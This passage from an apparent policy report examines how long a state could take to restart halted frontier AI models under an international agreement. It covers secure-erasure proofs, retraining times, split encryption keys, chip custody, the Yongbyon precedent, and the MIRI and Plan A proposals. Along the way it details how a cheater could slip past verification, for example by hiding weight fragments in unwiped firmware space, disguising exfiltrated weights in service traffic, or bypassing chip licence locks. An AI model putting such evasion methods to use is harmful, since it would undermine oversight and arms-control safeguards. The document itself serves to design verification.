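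Without something like this, the ordinary traffic of a running service could hide a copy of the weights being sent out. If each of the 10,000 replicas produces 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) per second, at about four bytes each, the service sends out 40 MB per second. If 1% of that were disguised weights, the whole model would be copied out in a month. The taps only cover the wires, so guards also have to watch for people carrying drives. Neither the taps nor the guards help with a copy taken out before the inspectors arrived.

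*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the asymmetric burden of proof for negative claims among the challenges of verifying AI agreements. The claim that all copies of the weights have been deleted has this problem, because one hidden copy would disprove it, but inspectors could check a million drives, find no copies, and still not have proved it.

### What a proof of secure erasure establishes

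Computer scientists can prove something narrower, that a particular device has erased its memory. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) describes a way to clear malicious software from cheap devices such as wireless sensors. In the basic procedure, the inspector sends the device enough random data to fill its writable memory, and the device has to send the same data back. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that returns all of it has no room left for anything else. The inspector can then install clean software.

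*Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) gives a formal definition. Let $V_{mem}$ be the data the inspector holds and $P_{mem}$ the data in the device. An erasure procedure is secure if every successful run includes a moment when

$$V_{mem} = P_{mem} \quad\text{and}\quad |V_{mem}| = \text{the device's writable memory}.$$

The definition covers one device, and even for that device the guarantee depends on assumptions. Perito and Tsudik assume that the inspector knows how much memory the device has, that nobody has modified the hardware, and that the device gets no outside help during the test. If a second machine helped, the device could send it the random data, keep its own old contents, and fetch the data back when the inspector asks for it.

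*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) weakens the last assumption. Its procedures tolerate an outside helper as long as communication with it is relatively slow. However, better guarantees can require more computation. In *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025), a procedure that erases the full memory and comes with a formal proof needs more computation than another that erases only a small fraction.

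None of this work is meant to rule out copies of the erased data elsewhere. One use Perito and Tsudik had in mind was a sensor that uploads its readings to a base station and then erases them. The erasure counts as a success even though the base station still has all the data.

### Wiping AI servers

Engineers have begun to try these proofs on AI hardware. samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes experiments at Amodo Design with Nvidia H200 chips. Sending a whole rack the 500 TB of random data needed to fill it would take two to three hours over a typical link, so the server generates the data itself from a short seed, following the method of Bursuc and colleagues. Each value it stores is a hash of the value's position $n$ and some earlier values:

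$$L(n) = H\big(n \,\|\, L(p_1) \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, L(p_k)\big),$$

where $p_1$ to $p_k$ are the earlier positions and $\|$ means joining the data end to end.

A cheater could leave some values out, keep the weights in the freed space and recompute the missing values when asked. To prevent this, the inspector sets a deadline, assumed to be one millisecond, and asks only for values that would take at least 65,536 hashes to recompute. The server's processor can compute only about 40,900 hashes in that time, so a cheater would miss the deadline, while an honest server would just look the values up.

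From these tests, samdorey estimates that wiping the chip memory and main memory of one tray of newer GB200 hardware would take 43 minutes. Wiping 15 TB of disks as well could bring the total to more than 24 hours. The drive tested had an advertised speed of 4,000 MB/s but averaged about 160 MiB/s when the engineers filled it completely.

The country with 100,000 chips in 12,500 servers could cut its model into pieces and hide just 84 MB on each server. Random checks would probably still find at least one piece. If the pieces were in chip memory, about 84,000 checks across the country, or seven per server, would have a 99% chance of doing so.

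A harder problem is that the procedure can't overwrite the part of each machine that holds the operating system and drivers. samdorey expects to get this part below 1 GiB, but 84 MB is only about 8% of 1 GiB. A cheater who found 84 MB of unused space there on every machine could keep the entire model, split across them, even if every server passed the wipe.

The inspectors also have to wipe everything at the same time, since a cheater could otherwise move the data from machines that haven't been wiped yet to machines that have. For the example country, that means wiping 12,500 servers and all their storage at once. Network switches have memory too, and samdorey leaves open how to wipe it.

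If the parties don't need the machines to keep working, the simpler option is to turn off the power, which clears the chips' memory, and shred the drives. Shredding is also safer than overwriting. According to *Beyond Algorithmic Proofs* (2025), overwriting a solid-state drive can leave 4% to 75% of the data intact, partly because the drive's own software controls where data is physically written. Proofs of erasure are more useful for a data centre that stays open, where inspectors want to know that no undeclared work survives from one period to the next.

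Other checks on AI hardware also cover only machines that the inspectors already know about. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) includes a test that uses hashing speed to tell whether data is in a chip's own memory. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, expects that timing could also distinguish a server's own memory from a neighbour's, because a local read takes around 0.1 microseconds and a request to another server takes one or two. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet demonstrated this over a network. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes secure hardware that could hash the weights a chip is running and confirm that they match an approved model.

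So deletion offers little protection against a government that planned to cheat from the start, since it would have kept a copy. It offers more protection against a later change of mind. If a government deletes its models in good faith and its successor wants them back three years later, the successor has to train them again.

A single figure for breakout time after deletion is misleading, because the time depends on whether a copy of the weights survives. Breakout would take 25 minutes with a copy and 145 days without one. If there is a 50% chance that a copy survives, the average is about 72 days, but breakout wouldn't take 72 days in either case. A rival that can't rule out a copy should plan for 25 minutes.

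### Retraining a deleted model

Suppose, however, that the deletion is real. The first section estimated 145 days to repeat a run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP on 100,000 chips. A fuller version of the calculation is

$$T = \frac{(1-s)\,C}{a\,N R u} + T_{\text{other}},$$

where $C$ is the compute of the original run, $s$ the share of it that a surviving saved state preserves, and $a$ the factor by which better methods have reduced the compute needed. $N$ is the number of chips, $R$ the speed of each and $u$ the fraction of that speed they reach in practice. $T_{\text{other}}$ covers preparation, testing and repairs. With $R = 10^{15}$ FLOP per second and $u = 0.4$, the first term gives these times:

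| Chips | Repeat of the original run | Methods need half the compute | Saved state from 90% survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 14.5 days | 7 days | 1.4 days |
| 100,000 | 145 days | 72 days | 14.5 days |
| 10,000 | 4 years | 2 years | 145 days |

The starting figure of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP is a 2025 estimate for xAI's Grok 4. The leading models of late 2026 may well have needed more, and training time on the same chips rises in proportion, so a run three times as large takes three times as long. Developers publish so little about training compute that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives confident estimates for only some notable models.

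A second run should go faster than the first because the developer knows which design worked and doesn't have to repeat the failed experiments. The code and settings take up very little space, and experienced staff remember much of what matters anyway. The training data may also still be available. Thirty trillion tokens of text would fill about 120 TB, which is more than a hundred times the size of the weights but would still fit on a few shelves of drives.

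Methods also keep improving, unless the halt stops research too. Scher and colleagues expect models trained with a given amount of compute to become more capable over time, so matching an old model should take less compute. If the compute needed halved each year, and the country's total computing power grew 16-fold over two years, as in Gan's scenario, the 145 days would shrink to a little over two. $T_{\text{other}}$ would then be most of the delay, and better methods might not reduce it much.

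Other things would slow the cheater down. The 145-day estimate is for a run that uses every chip and has no long interruptions. A million chips may not reach 40% of their maximum speed on one job. Modern models also go through reinforcement learning after the main run, which takes time even with plenty of chips. If the developer deleted the data along with the weights, staff would have to collect and clean it again. The total delay would vary by country, but a $T_{\text{other}}$ of a few weeks to a few months seems plausible for an experienced team.

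Retraining a deleted model takes longest when it has to be done in secret. A country that hid 10,000 chips from inspectors would need four years to repeat the example training run, but could use the same chips to run more than a thousand copies of a model it had kept. If the weights were really deleted, a cheater would therefore have to commit a much larger and longer violation, which would give inspectors more to notice. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would add a legal barrier by banning any training run above $10^{24}$ FLOP, a limit the repeat run would exceed by a factor of 500.

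### Open-weight and distilled models

A country that has lost its best model can still run the best open-weight model. Developers publish the weights of these models for anyone to download, and nobody can recall the copies that thousands of people have saved. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. If that gap held when the halt began, deleting the leading models would set a cheater back by about four months of progress, however long retraining took. The cheater could start running the open-weight model as quickly as any other model whose weights it holds.

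How much deleting the weights delays a cheater depends on what the agreement forbids. If it forbids running one particular model, retraining time is still the right measure of the delay. If it forbids a level of capability that open models have already reached, deletion adds no delay. If it forbids a level that open models have not yet reached, a cheater would probably start from an open model and train it further, which should take less compute than training from scratch.

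Even destroying every published copy of somewhat older models wouldn't make a halt much harder to reverse. Scher and colleagues give training figures of about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and $5 \times 10^{24}$ for gpt-oss-120B, both open-weight models from 2025. At the rate used above, 100,000 chips could repeat the gpt-oss-120B training run in about 35 hours.

Even after the weights are deleted, a developer could recover much of the model's ability through distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger model's answers. A cheater could save those answers before the halt. Ten million answers of 2,000 tokens each would take up about 80 GB, less than a tenth of the space of the weights. Rivals could also collect answers by using the service. The safeguards in *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), a technical draft on protecting AI models, target unauthorised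 extraction, but a party with permission to collect ordinary answers could still train on them. Distillation would provide a better starting point after deletion, though the new model would usually be weaker than the deleted one.

### Deleting models to gain two or three years

The best argument for deletion is that models speed up the development of their successors, so the last fifth of the way to a dangerous system should take less time than the fifth before it. A limit just below the dangerous level could leave inspectors almost no time to catch a violation. One proposal from September 2026 would therefore set this limit by working backwards from breakout time, as the negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal did.

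In this proposal, the dangerous level is an AI that can carry out AI research entirely by itself or help someone mount a biological attack. The permitted level should be low enough that a skilled and well-funded team would need at least two to three years to reach the dangerous level from there. The proposal's author thinks that AI development, at its current pace, is only one to two years from the dangerous level, and would therefore destroy at least the weights of OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1.

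The two to three years include a margin for error. The author wants a true breakout time of at least one year, so that slow institutions can react. If the estimate is three times too long, an estimated three years would still leave one year, but an estimated one year would leave only four months. If somebody leaked a more efficient training method, the authority in charge could also lower the limit by ordering the deletion of the strongest permitted model and falling back to the one before.

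The principle seems right, but going by the proposal's own numbers, deletion probably wouldn't set a cheater back far enough. The proposal puts open-weight models six to eight months behind the frontier. If deletion took everyone back to that point and a cheater then advanced at the current pace, it would reach the dangerous level in 18 to 32 months, compared with a target of 24 to 36. With Epoch's estimate of a four-month gap, it would take 16 to 28 months. A cheater would probably advance more slowly than today's whole industry, but the models it kept would speed it up.

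Reducing the number of chips would add more time. In the growth model from Gan's paper, cutting research compute to a quarter halves the pace, so the 16 to 28 months would become 32 to 56 if the cheater relied on its own research. Under the proposal, a stronger permitted model with fewer chips can have the same breakout time as a weaker one with more. It makes sense to get most of the delay from limiting chips, since inspectors can count them.

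The movable limit would give people a good reason to hide copies of permitted models now, because the authority might later order them to delete those models. The authority also can't withdraw a model whose weights are public. The proposal's response to such a release is to reduce the computing power that anyone may hold, which is sensible but again relies on controlling chips.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, and they set their training limits low for that reason. A threefold margin helps, but if AI research speeds up sharply as it nears those capabilities, the estimate could be off by more than a factor of three, and a cheater could reach them sooner than expected. A country that deletes its models would also be at a disadvantage if its rival secretly kept its own.

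### Encrypting the weights and splitting the key

Deletion can't be undone by agreement, which is awkward if the parties hope to resume one day. They could instead encrypt the weights so that neither can open them alone. In the simplest scheme, each party contributes a random number, $K_1$ and $K_2$, and the encryption key is

$$K = K_1 \oplus K_2,$$

where $\oplus$ compares the two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Somebody who has only $K_1$ knows nothing about $K$, because every possible key is still equally likely. With a third party involved, a different scheme can let any two of the three recover the key, so that one lost share doesn't destroy the model.

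The country that owns the model must never see the whole key, because a 256-bit key is only 32 bytes and a person could copy it onto a scrap of paper. One way to prevent this is to encrypt the weights twice. The owner first encrypts them with its own key, so the rival can't read them. A device that the rival trusts then encrypts the result with a second key that the owner never sees. Decrypting the weights requires both keys.

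If this is the only copy, restart time now depends on how long the owner would need to get the rival's key by consent, theft or force. If the rival destroys its key, the weights are effectively gone. Destroying the key would be much quicker than overwriting drives, but *Beyond Algorithmic Proofs* warns that most proposals for destroying data this way lack real-world tests, and that they can fail if keys are poorly managed or data is left in a cache.

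The rival also needs to know that the encrypted file contains the real model. Otherwise, a country could hand over a terabyte of random numbers and keep the weights. Secure hardware like that described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* could compare the file's hash with that of the model in public use before encryption. In 2025, this technology was estimated to be one to four years from being ready for production.

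Even if the procedure works perfectly, it locks only the file that goes into it. The owner could restart without asking anyone if it kept an earlier copy of the weights, either readable or encrypted only with its own key. The same risk returns whenever the parties unlock the model for a permitted purpose, because the weights have to be readable in a chip's memory while the model runs.

Split keys would work better for a model trained after the inspectors arrive. If taps and guards cover the data centre from the first day of training, and the weights leave only in encrypted form, the other side has some reason to believe that no earlier copy exists. For models that already exist, the other side would have to take the owner's word for this.

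## How custody of the hardware lengthens a restart

A cheater can hide a copy of the weights on a portable drive, but the chips needed to run a large service are bulky, give off a lot of heat and can't be copied. An agreement can therefore put the chips under custody, meaning physical or technical control by someone other than the party that agreed to stop using them. Custody can delay the restart of a large service by anywhere from zero to many months. It delays a cheater who wants to run only a few replicas much less, because a model with a trillion parameters fits on 16 chips.

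### Seven forms of custody

The table lists forms of custody roughly from weakest to strongest. It uses the example service from the earlier sections, which ran 10,000 replicas on 80,000 chips and could restart in about 25 minutes from an idle site with the power on. The times are estimates for an owner who still has the weights and the staff.

| Custody | What the owner must undo | Time to 10,000 replicas | Would the rival see it? | Available today? |
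|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power off, chips in place | Restore power and cooling | Half a day | Probably, from heat and power use | Yes |
| Seals and cameras | Cut the seals | Half a day | Yes, if somebody is watching | Yes, in nuclear safeguards |
| Fast network removed | Carry the weights to each server | 2–3 days | Only from inside the building | Yes |
| Licence that the rival must renew | Break or bypass the lock | Days with a prepared bypass, otherwise unknown | Perhaps not | Not in a form that would stop a state |
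| Monitored site at home | Expel the inspectors | Under an hour if the servers are on | Yes, at once | In part |
| Site within the rival's reach | Hold the site against the rival | Under an hour, until the rival acts | Yes | No |
| Destruction | Replace the chips, and perhaps the building | 4–12 months for a new site, if chips are available | Probably, at this scale | Yes |

Seals add almost no time to a restart, because every seal in the building could be cut during the 12 hours that the power company in the example needs to bring up the load. They do provide warning, but how much depends on how quickly somebody notices the damage. The technology is at least mature. The IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote in the commentary on their draft agreement.

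Scher and colleagues note that, with 2025 methods, training needs far more bandwidth between chips than inference does, so a data centre whose fast network was replaced with slow cables could run models but not train them. This is useful for an agreement that permits inference, but it would only slightly delay a restart after a halt that forbids inference. Each replica in the example fits on one server, whose eight chips are still connected to each other, so the owner has lost only the quick way of distributing the file. If 100 people each carry a drive from server to server and spend half an hour at each, they can load 10,000 servers in 50 hours.

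Refitting the network for training would take longer. At eight cables per server and five minutes per cable, recabling 12,500 servers would take about 8,300 hours of work, or roughly ten days for 100 technicians. If the inspectors have also taken the switches, the owner has to buy new ones, which might take months.

### Locks that need the rival's permission

Under a licence lock, a secure part of each chip would check for a signed message before letting the chip run. The rival holds the signing key and sends a new message at intervals, and the chips stop running if the messages stop. The owner can't realistically forge the signature, so to run the chips without the rival's messages it has to steal the key, replace the part that checks signatures or find a flaw in the lock.

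Suppose engineers find a flaw that takes half an hour of hands-on work per chip to exploit. One technician could ready the eight chips of one server in four hours, but all 80,000 chips would take 40,000 hours of work, or ten days for 500 technicians working eight hours a day. If software alone can exploit the flaw, the whole service might return almost as fast as it would from an idle site. A government also has plenty of time to look for flaws during a long halt, with thousands of identical chips to practise on.

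The length of the licence also matters if the chips are allowed to do other work during the halt. A cheater would act just after a renewal, so a 30-day licence would give it 30 days of use at full scale. A one-day licence would reduce this to one day, but a broken connection could then shut down a hospital's permitted AI service.

No government could rely on such locks today. Scher and colleagues repeat an estimate of two to five years for developing mechanisms that could withstand a capable state that fears getting caught, although weaker ones might be ready in months. They think retrofitting existing chips could take one to two years if inspectors already know where the chips are. Finke (2026) mentions proposals in which signatories collectively hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, but *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* plans for the case where signatories don't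 hold those keys.

Custody at a monitored site adds little delay if the site still runs permitted models, because its servers are on, its software works and its staff are at their desks. Once soldiers have escorted the inspectors out, the halted model could be running again in under an hour. A restart at a site that is switched off and otherwise unguarded would take half a day, though the rival gets better warning from a site with inspectors. To get both warning and delay, an agreement would have to concentrate permitted work in some buildings and keep the power off in the rest.

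### What happened at Yongbyon

There is no measured case of a state reversing custody of AI chips. The closest precedent is North Korea's nuclear complex at Yongbyon, which the country has restarted twice after an agreement. A small reactor there, rated at 5 megawatts of electricity, produces plutonium in its fuel. A reprocessing plant separates the plutonium from the used fuel, and another facility makes new fuel rods.

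Under the 1994 Agreed Framework with the United States, North Korea froze all three. The equipment stayed in place, where IAEA inspectors applied seals and installed cameras, and about 8,000 used fuel rods went into sealed canisters in a storage pond.

North Korea announced on 12 December 2002 that it would end the freeze, and before the end of the month its technicians had cut the seals and disabled the cameras. The last inspectors left on 31 December. The reactor was running again by the end of February 2003, about 11 weeks after the announcement, although it had stood idle for nearly nine years.

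In 2007, talks between six countries produced a second deal. This time the aim was "disablement", which meant removing or damaging enough equipment to slow a restart without demolishing the site. Work began that November under the supervision of US experts. The parties agreed on 11 steps, which included the following:

- At the reactor, workers would unload the fuel, remove the machinery that moves the control rods, cut the pipes of the outer cooling loop and strip out the inside of the cooling tower.
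- At the reprocessing plant, they would cut steam lines and remove the drive mechanisms from the equipment that handles and cuts up used fuel.
- At the fuel plant, they would take out furnaces, tanks and lathes, and put them into storage.

North Korea had completed eight of the 11 steps by mid-2008. In June it also blew up the cooling tower in front of television cameras.

US officials wanted the disabled Yongbyon complex to take about a year to recover. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who had visited Yongbyon, estimated six to 12 months for all the facilities. In September 2008, during a dispute over the deal, North Korea had the IAEA remove its seals from the reprocessing plant and said it would introduce nuclear material within a week. A compromise in October stopped that attempt, but in April 2009 North Korea left the talks for good and expelled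 the inspectors.

| Facility | Custody beforehand | Announcement | First sign of operation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | Seals and cameras | 12 December 2002 | End of February 2003 | 11 weeks |
| Reprocessing plant | Partial disablement | 14 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 11 days |
| Reactor | Disablement, and no cooling tower | 2 April 2013 | Late August 2013 | Nearly 5 months |

The 11-day figure relies on North Korea's own statement that reprocessing had begun. The evidence for the 2013 restart was steam and cooling water that the IAEA and outside analysts saw in satellite images. North Korea cooled the reactor with river water and never rebuilt the cooling tower. All three times are measured from a public announcement. Preparation could have begun earlier, so the true times may be somewhat longer.

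On these figures, disablement roughly doubled the time the reactor needed to restart, but still fell short of the year officials had hoped for. Some of the extra delay in 2013 probably came from four more years of neglect and the missing tower, so the agreed steps may have added less delay than the doubling suggests.

The reprocessing plant is the more relevant case for AI. The used fuel rods already contained the plutonium, and North Korea only had to extract it. It said it had finished reprocessing the 8,000 rods by the end of August 2009, while the reactor was still shut. Negotiators had spent much of their effort on the reactor, which was slower to restart, but the reprocessing plant gave North Korea plutonium within months. A country with retained weights is in a similar position because it has already done the expensive part of the work.

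### The draft agreement from MIRI

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft agreement with the most detailed custody rules of any proposal for a halt so far. MIRI is a US organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. The agreement measures chips in H100-equivalents. An H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second, the same as the chips in the example country.

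Every group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Each country would submit a register of chip locations and serial numbers and update it at least every 90 days. It would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and inspectors could watch the move. Broken chips would count as working until officials had certified their destruction, so that an owner could not write off good chips and keep them.

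Large data centres could stay where they are, under their present owners, with inspectors inside. Only smaller collections of chips would have to move. Inspectors could use cameras, measurements of power and heat, and repeat runs of declared work to check that the chips are doing what the owner says. If these checks don't give enough assurance, the chips must be off, and inspectors must keep confirming it.

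The training rules are based on the same unit of sixteen H100s, which would take about a week to perform $10^{22}$ FLOP and two years to perform $10^{24}$. Training above $10^{22}$ FLOP would need approval, and the ban begins at $10^{24}$. For models that already exist, the ban on further training starts at $10^{23}$.

None of this forbids inference with existing models. Scher and colleagues want people to be able to keep using current AI services, and they think it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than to verify that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. As of August 2025, they did not think existing models were capable enough to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. Much stronger models have appeared since. Scher and colleagues accept in the draft's commentary that if a model can do catastrophic harm through inference alone, an agreement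 would have to control inference too, with more invasive measures.

The 16-chip limit would be too high for a halt on inference, because a cluster that size could still run the example model. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory, which is also the draft's memory limit. The model takes up 1,050 GB, so one replica would fit in the largest undeclared cluster, with 230 GB left for the requests it is handling. At half a byte per parameter, two replicas would fit. One of the example country's own servers, with 1,536 GB, would exceed the memory limit and need declaring. The 16 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and at the 1,000 tokens per second assumed earlier, one replica would produce 86 million tokens a day.

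Lowering the limit would help only partly, because small clusters are hard to find. Scher and colleagues expect that data centres with 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find those with around 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think detection may become quite difficult below 100. At 16 H100-equivalents per replica, clusters of these sizes could run about 6,250, 625, 62 and six replicas. A hidden service of a few dozen replicas might well escape detection, while one of several thousand would have to be spread over many sites to stay hidden.

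The 120 days are also a weak point, because a country that meant to hide chips would do it before the first register was due. The draft's commentary considers introducing monitoring in stages, with the largest data centres covered within ten days and those above 10,000 chips in the following 30. That would suit the inspectors' limited capacity but leave more time to hide small collections of chips.

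### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published Plan A, the design that Gan examines, in July 2026 and describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Unlike the MIRI draft, Plan A lets AI development continue for some years under supervision, and the project expects the number of chips to grow enormously. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the plan's chip rules in *Introducing Plan A*.

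The United States and China would first take joint control of new chips. This is the easy step, because only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories can make them. Auditors in the factories would check that every new chip goes to a licensed customer. The two countries would then look for existing chips by checking the makers' customer records and huge data centres, where most of the chips are. They would move the chips they found to audited data centres called whitesites. Preparing the monitoring equipment for these sites would take another one to two years.

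Plan A also puts the new data centres where the rival can reach them. According to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the research organisation Forethought, nearly all US data centres would be in Mongolia and nearly all Chinese ones in Canada. US chips would stop working without encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need the same messages from the US. The arrangement depends on a threat to destroy the data centres of a side that cheats.

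Siting of this kind doesn't lengthen a restart, because a country could load a forbidden model in Mongolia as quickly as at home. It shortens how long the model runs after the restart, provided that the rival notices and acts. Forethought doubts that the rival would do either, and adds that the owner might have secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism on its chips beforehand. Destroying a site also doesn't affect copies of the weights stored elsewhere, which exist from the first day of a halt where both sides openly keep the weights.

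After mutual destruction, each country would still have some chips, because Plan A keeps a reserve in "cold storage" that the other side has agreed not to threaten. Forethought gives the shares of this reserve as 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everybody else, to match the balance before the deal. The reserve would not be secret and would be large enough to restart some service, so custody under Plan A is not meant to make a restart impossible.

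Custody gets harder as the stock of chips grows. Forethought calculates that the world's total computing power in the scenario grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. One percent of the 2033 stock would then equal the entire 2030 stock, so 99% coverage would miss about a hundred times as much computing power in 2033 as in 2030.

### What the untracked chips could do

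Plan A's supplement on covert projects estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The number of chips in the remaining 1.5% depends greatly on which total is used, and *Introducing Plan A* applies the figure both to existing chips in general and to China's chips in particular.

Estimates based on chip sales put the world's stock at about 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by then, roughly a third of the country's computing power, which implies a Chinese total of about 2 million. The table also includes the secret Chinese project in one branch of Plan A's scenario, which has about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, when the world has around 200 million.

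Each replica needs 16 H100-equivalents here, for the memory. Training times come from the same formula and assumptions as before.

| Untracked chips | H100-equivalents | Replicas | Repeat of a $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP run | A run ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% of China's, end of 2025 | 30,000 | about 1,900 | 16 months | 13 years |
| 1.5% of the world's, end of 2025 | 225,000 | about 14,000 | 64 days | 21 months |
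| Secret project in Plan A, 2029 | 500,000 | about 31,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months |

The world's stock has probably more than doubled since the end of 2025, and the middle row would rise with it.

Custody would not prevent a small restart. Even the smallest remainder in the table could run nearly 2,000 replicas, and a government that wanted the model for its own analysts or hackers might need only a few dozen. Custody would not necessarily keep a restart small either, since a single cheater with 1.5% of the world's chips could run the whole 10,000-replica service and have capacity left over. The tracked chips, at 15 million H100-equivalents, could run over 900,000 replicas, but that comparison offers little reassurance if those chips are off.

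Custody limits a cheater mainly in training, and the table understates this limit because it treats the hidden chips as one machine. If intelligence services can find sites with around 10,000 chips, a cheater would have to split 225,000 hidden chips across at least 23 sites, each drawing up to 15 MW at the power use assumed earlier. The split would not affect the replicas, but it would slow a training run, which has to pass data between the sites constantly.

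This helps to explain a claim that otherwise looks inconsistent with the table. *Introducing Plan A* reports a calculation that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from the hidden 1.5%. Repeating an old run is much easier. To gain a decisive advantage, the project would have to get well beyond every model the other side has, which takes many experiments as well as one large run. The permitted projects would also be advancing, with most of the world's chips. In a complete halt they would stand still, so a cheater would have less far to go and a decade would probably be an overestimate.

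The decade-long estimate also depends on the 98.5% figure, which seems optimistic for China. If China has 2 million H100-equivalents and 660,000 of them were smuggled in, inspectors would have to find more than 95% of the smuggled chips to get the missing share down to 1.5%, even if they found all the others. Customer records are least useful for finding smuggled chips, and the number to look for is uncertain. Epoch AI gives a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

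Smugglers hid the chips from the US government, but not necessarily from China's. Many of them may be in ordinary commercial data centres that Chinese officials could locate within weeks if they wanted to cooperate. The difficulty is that they may not want to. Plan A's supplement gives a median estimate that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power, which would have been 75,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 3.75% of China's computing power.

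Joint control of chip factories reduces the problem of hidden chips over time. Chips typically stay in use for only a few years, and if every new one goes to a monitored site, a cheater can't replace those that fail. The hidden stock would shrink slowly while the rest of the world's grew. This helps least in an early halt, because almost all existing chips were sold before anyone was tracking them.

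Ordinary consumer devices are a smaller worry for training. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites an estimate from Plan A that training a single frontier model would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers. A government could hardly commandeer that many unnoticed.

### Replacing chips and buildings

If the parties destroy the hardware, a restart takes as long as replacing it. Finke, citing Epoch AI, gives about four months for the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. The fastest planned schedule for a one-gigawatt site is 12 months. The example service draws 120 MW, so four months seems a fair lower estimate for a country with experienced builders and a power supply. A government could be faster if it had prepared an empty hall in advance or taken over a warehouse with a strong grid connection. If the agreement required destroying only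 the chips, the country would not need to construct a new building.

Replacing destroyed chips might take very little time. Suppose the world's stock doubles every six months, as Gan assumes for the pause. Starting from 15 million H100-equivalents, the factories would add another 15 million in half a year, or about 82,000 a day, slightly more than the 80,000 the example service needs. As long as the factories run and will sell to the cheater, it can recover from the destruction of its chips by paying for new ones and waiting its turn to receive them.

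Destroying hardware therefore has to be combined with control of chip production, which is unusually feasible because the supply chain depends on so few companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, and two or three companies dominate production of the specialized memory that AI chips use. A country without these suppliers would have to rely on what it could make or smuggle. China's own chip industry is smaller but produces notable AI chips, so the delay would be shorter there than almost anywhere else outside the existing supply chain.

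Under the MIRI draft, the governing council could also cap yearly production of AI chips, so that factories replace old chips without building up a surplus for a quick breakout. Its commentary considers the stronger option of dismantling both the chips and the supply chain, after which a country might take "a decade or more" to build what it needs. Scher and colleagues decided against this because they think inspectors can track chips well enough and they don't want to lose the benefits of permitted AI. Forethought argues that giving up the factories and the industry around them would also be extremely costly, and that governments would face great pressure not to do it.

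Dismantling would also increase the value of any chips that stayed hidden. A secret stock of 100,000 chips is a small share of the world's many millions, but it might be the largest AI cluster in existence if everyone else had destroyed theirs.

And a cheater with the weights does not strictly need AI chips. A server with ordinary processors can hold the example model if it has 1.5 TB of main memory, which companies can buy today. Its speed is then limited mostly by how fast it can read that memory:

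$$\text{tokens per second} \approx \frac{\text{memory speed}}{\text{bytes read per token}}.$$

A server that reads 500 GB per second would produce about one token every two seconds from a model that uses all its parameters for every token. Many large models use only a small part of their parameters at a time. If that part is 5%, the server reads about 52 GB per token and produces nearly ten tokens per second. This is around 1% of the speed assumed for a replica on AI chips, so matching the original service would take about a million such servers. A small team could use a single server to get answers from the halted model within a day of deciding to.

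## Measuring the delay between cheating and a response

Unless governments had agreed on a response in advance, they would probably need at least a week or two to act on a violation of an AI halt, even if they detected it on the first day. If the cheater ran the model at a secret site, a response might take years. A restart takes from under an hour to about six months, so the halted model would often be running again before governments responded.

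The delay has six parts. A sign of the violation appears, somebody notices it, and investigators confirm what it means. Leaders then accept the finding, choose a response and carry it out. The first four parts are the detection delay, and the last two are the response delay.

Nobody has measured this delay for AI, but the Cold War provides a fast case and a slow one. In 1962, the Soviet Union secretly moved nuclear missiles to Cuba, contrary to its assurances. The first missiles arrived in mid-September, about four weeks before a US spy plane photographed them on 14 October. Analysts recognised them the next day, and President Kennedy was told on the 16th. He announced a naval blockade on the 22nd, and it took effect on the 24th. The US government was treating the matter as an emergency, and its response still took ten days from the photograph.

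The slow case is a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which the Soviet Union built in breach of a 1972 treaty on missile defences. US satellites spotted it in mid-1983, and the United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty in January 1984. The Soviet government admitted the violation in October 1989.

| Part of the delay | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A sign appears | Minutes to years | A reopened public service is visible at once; Iran's Fordow plant stayed out of public view for at least two years |
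| Somebody notices | Minutes to a month | A live alarm, or a monthly inspection |
| Investigators confirm it | A day to nine months | The missiles in Cuba; a suspected North Korean site in 1998–99 |
| Leaders accept it | A day to six months | Cuba; Krasnoyarsk |
| Leaders choose an answer | Six days to several years | Cuba; UN sanctions on Iran |
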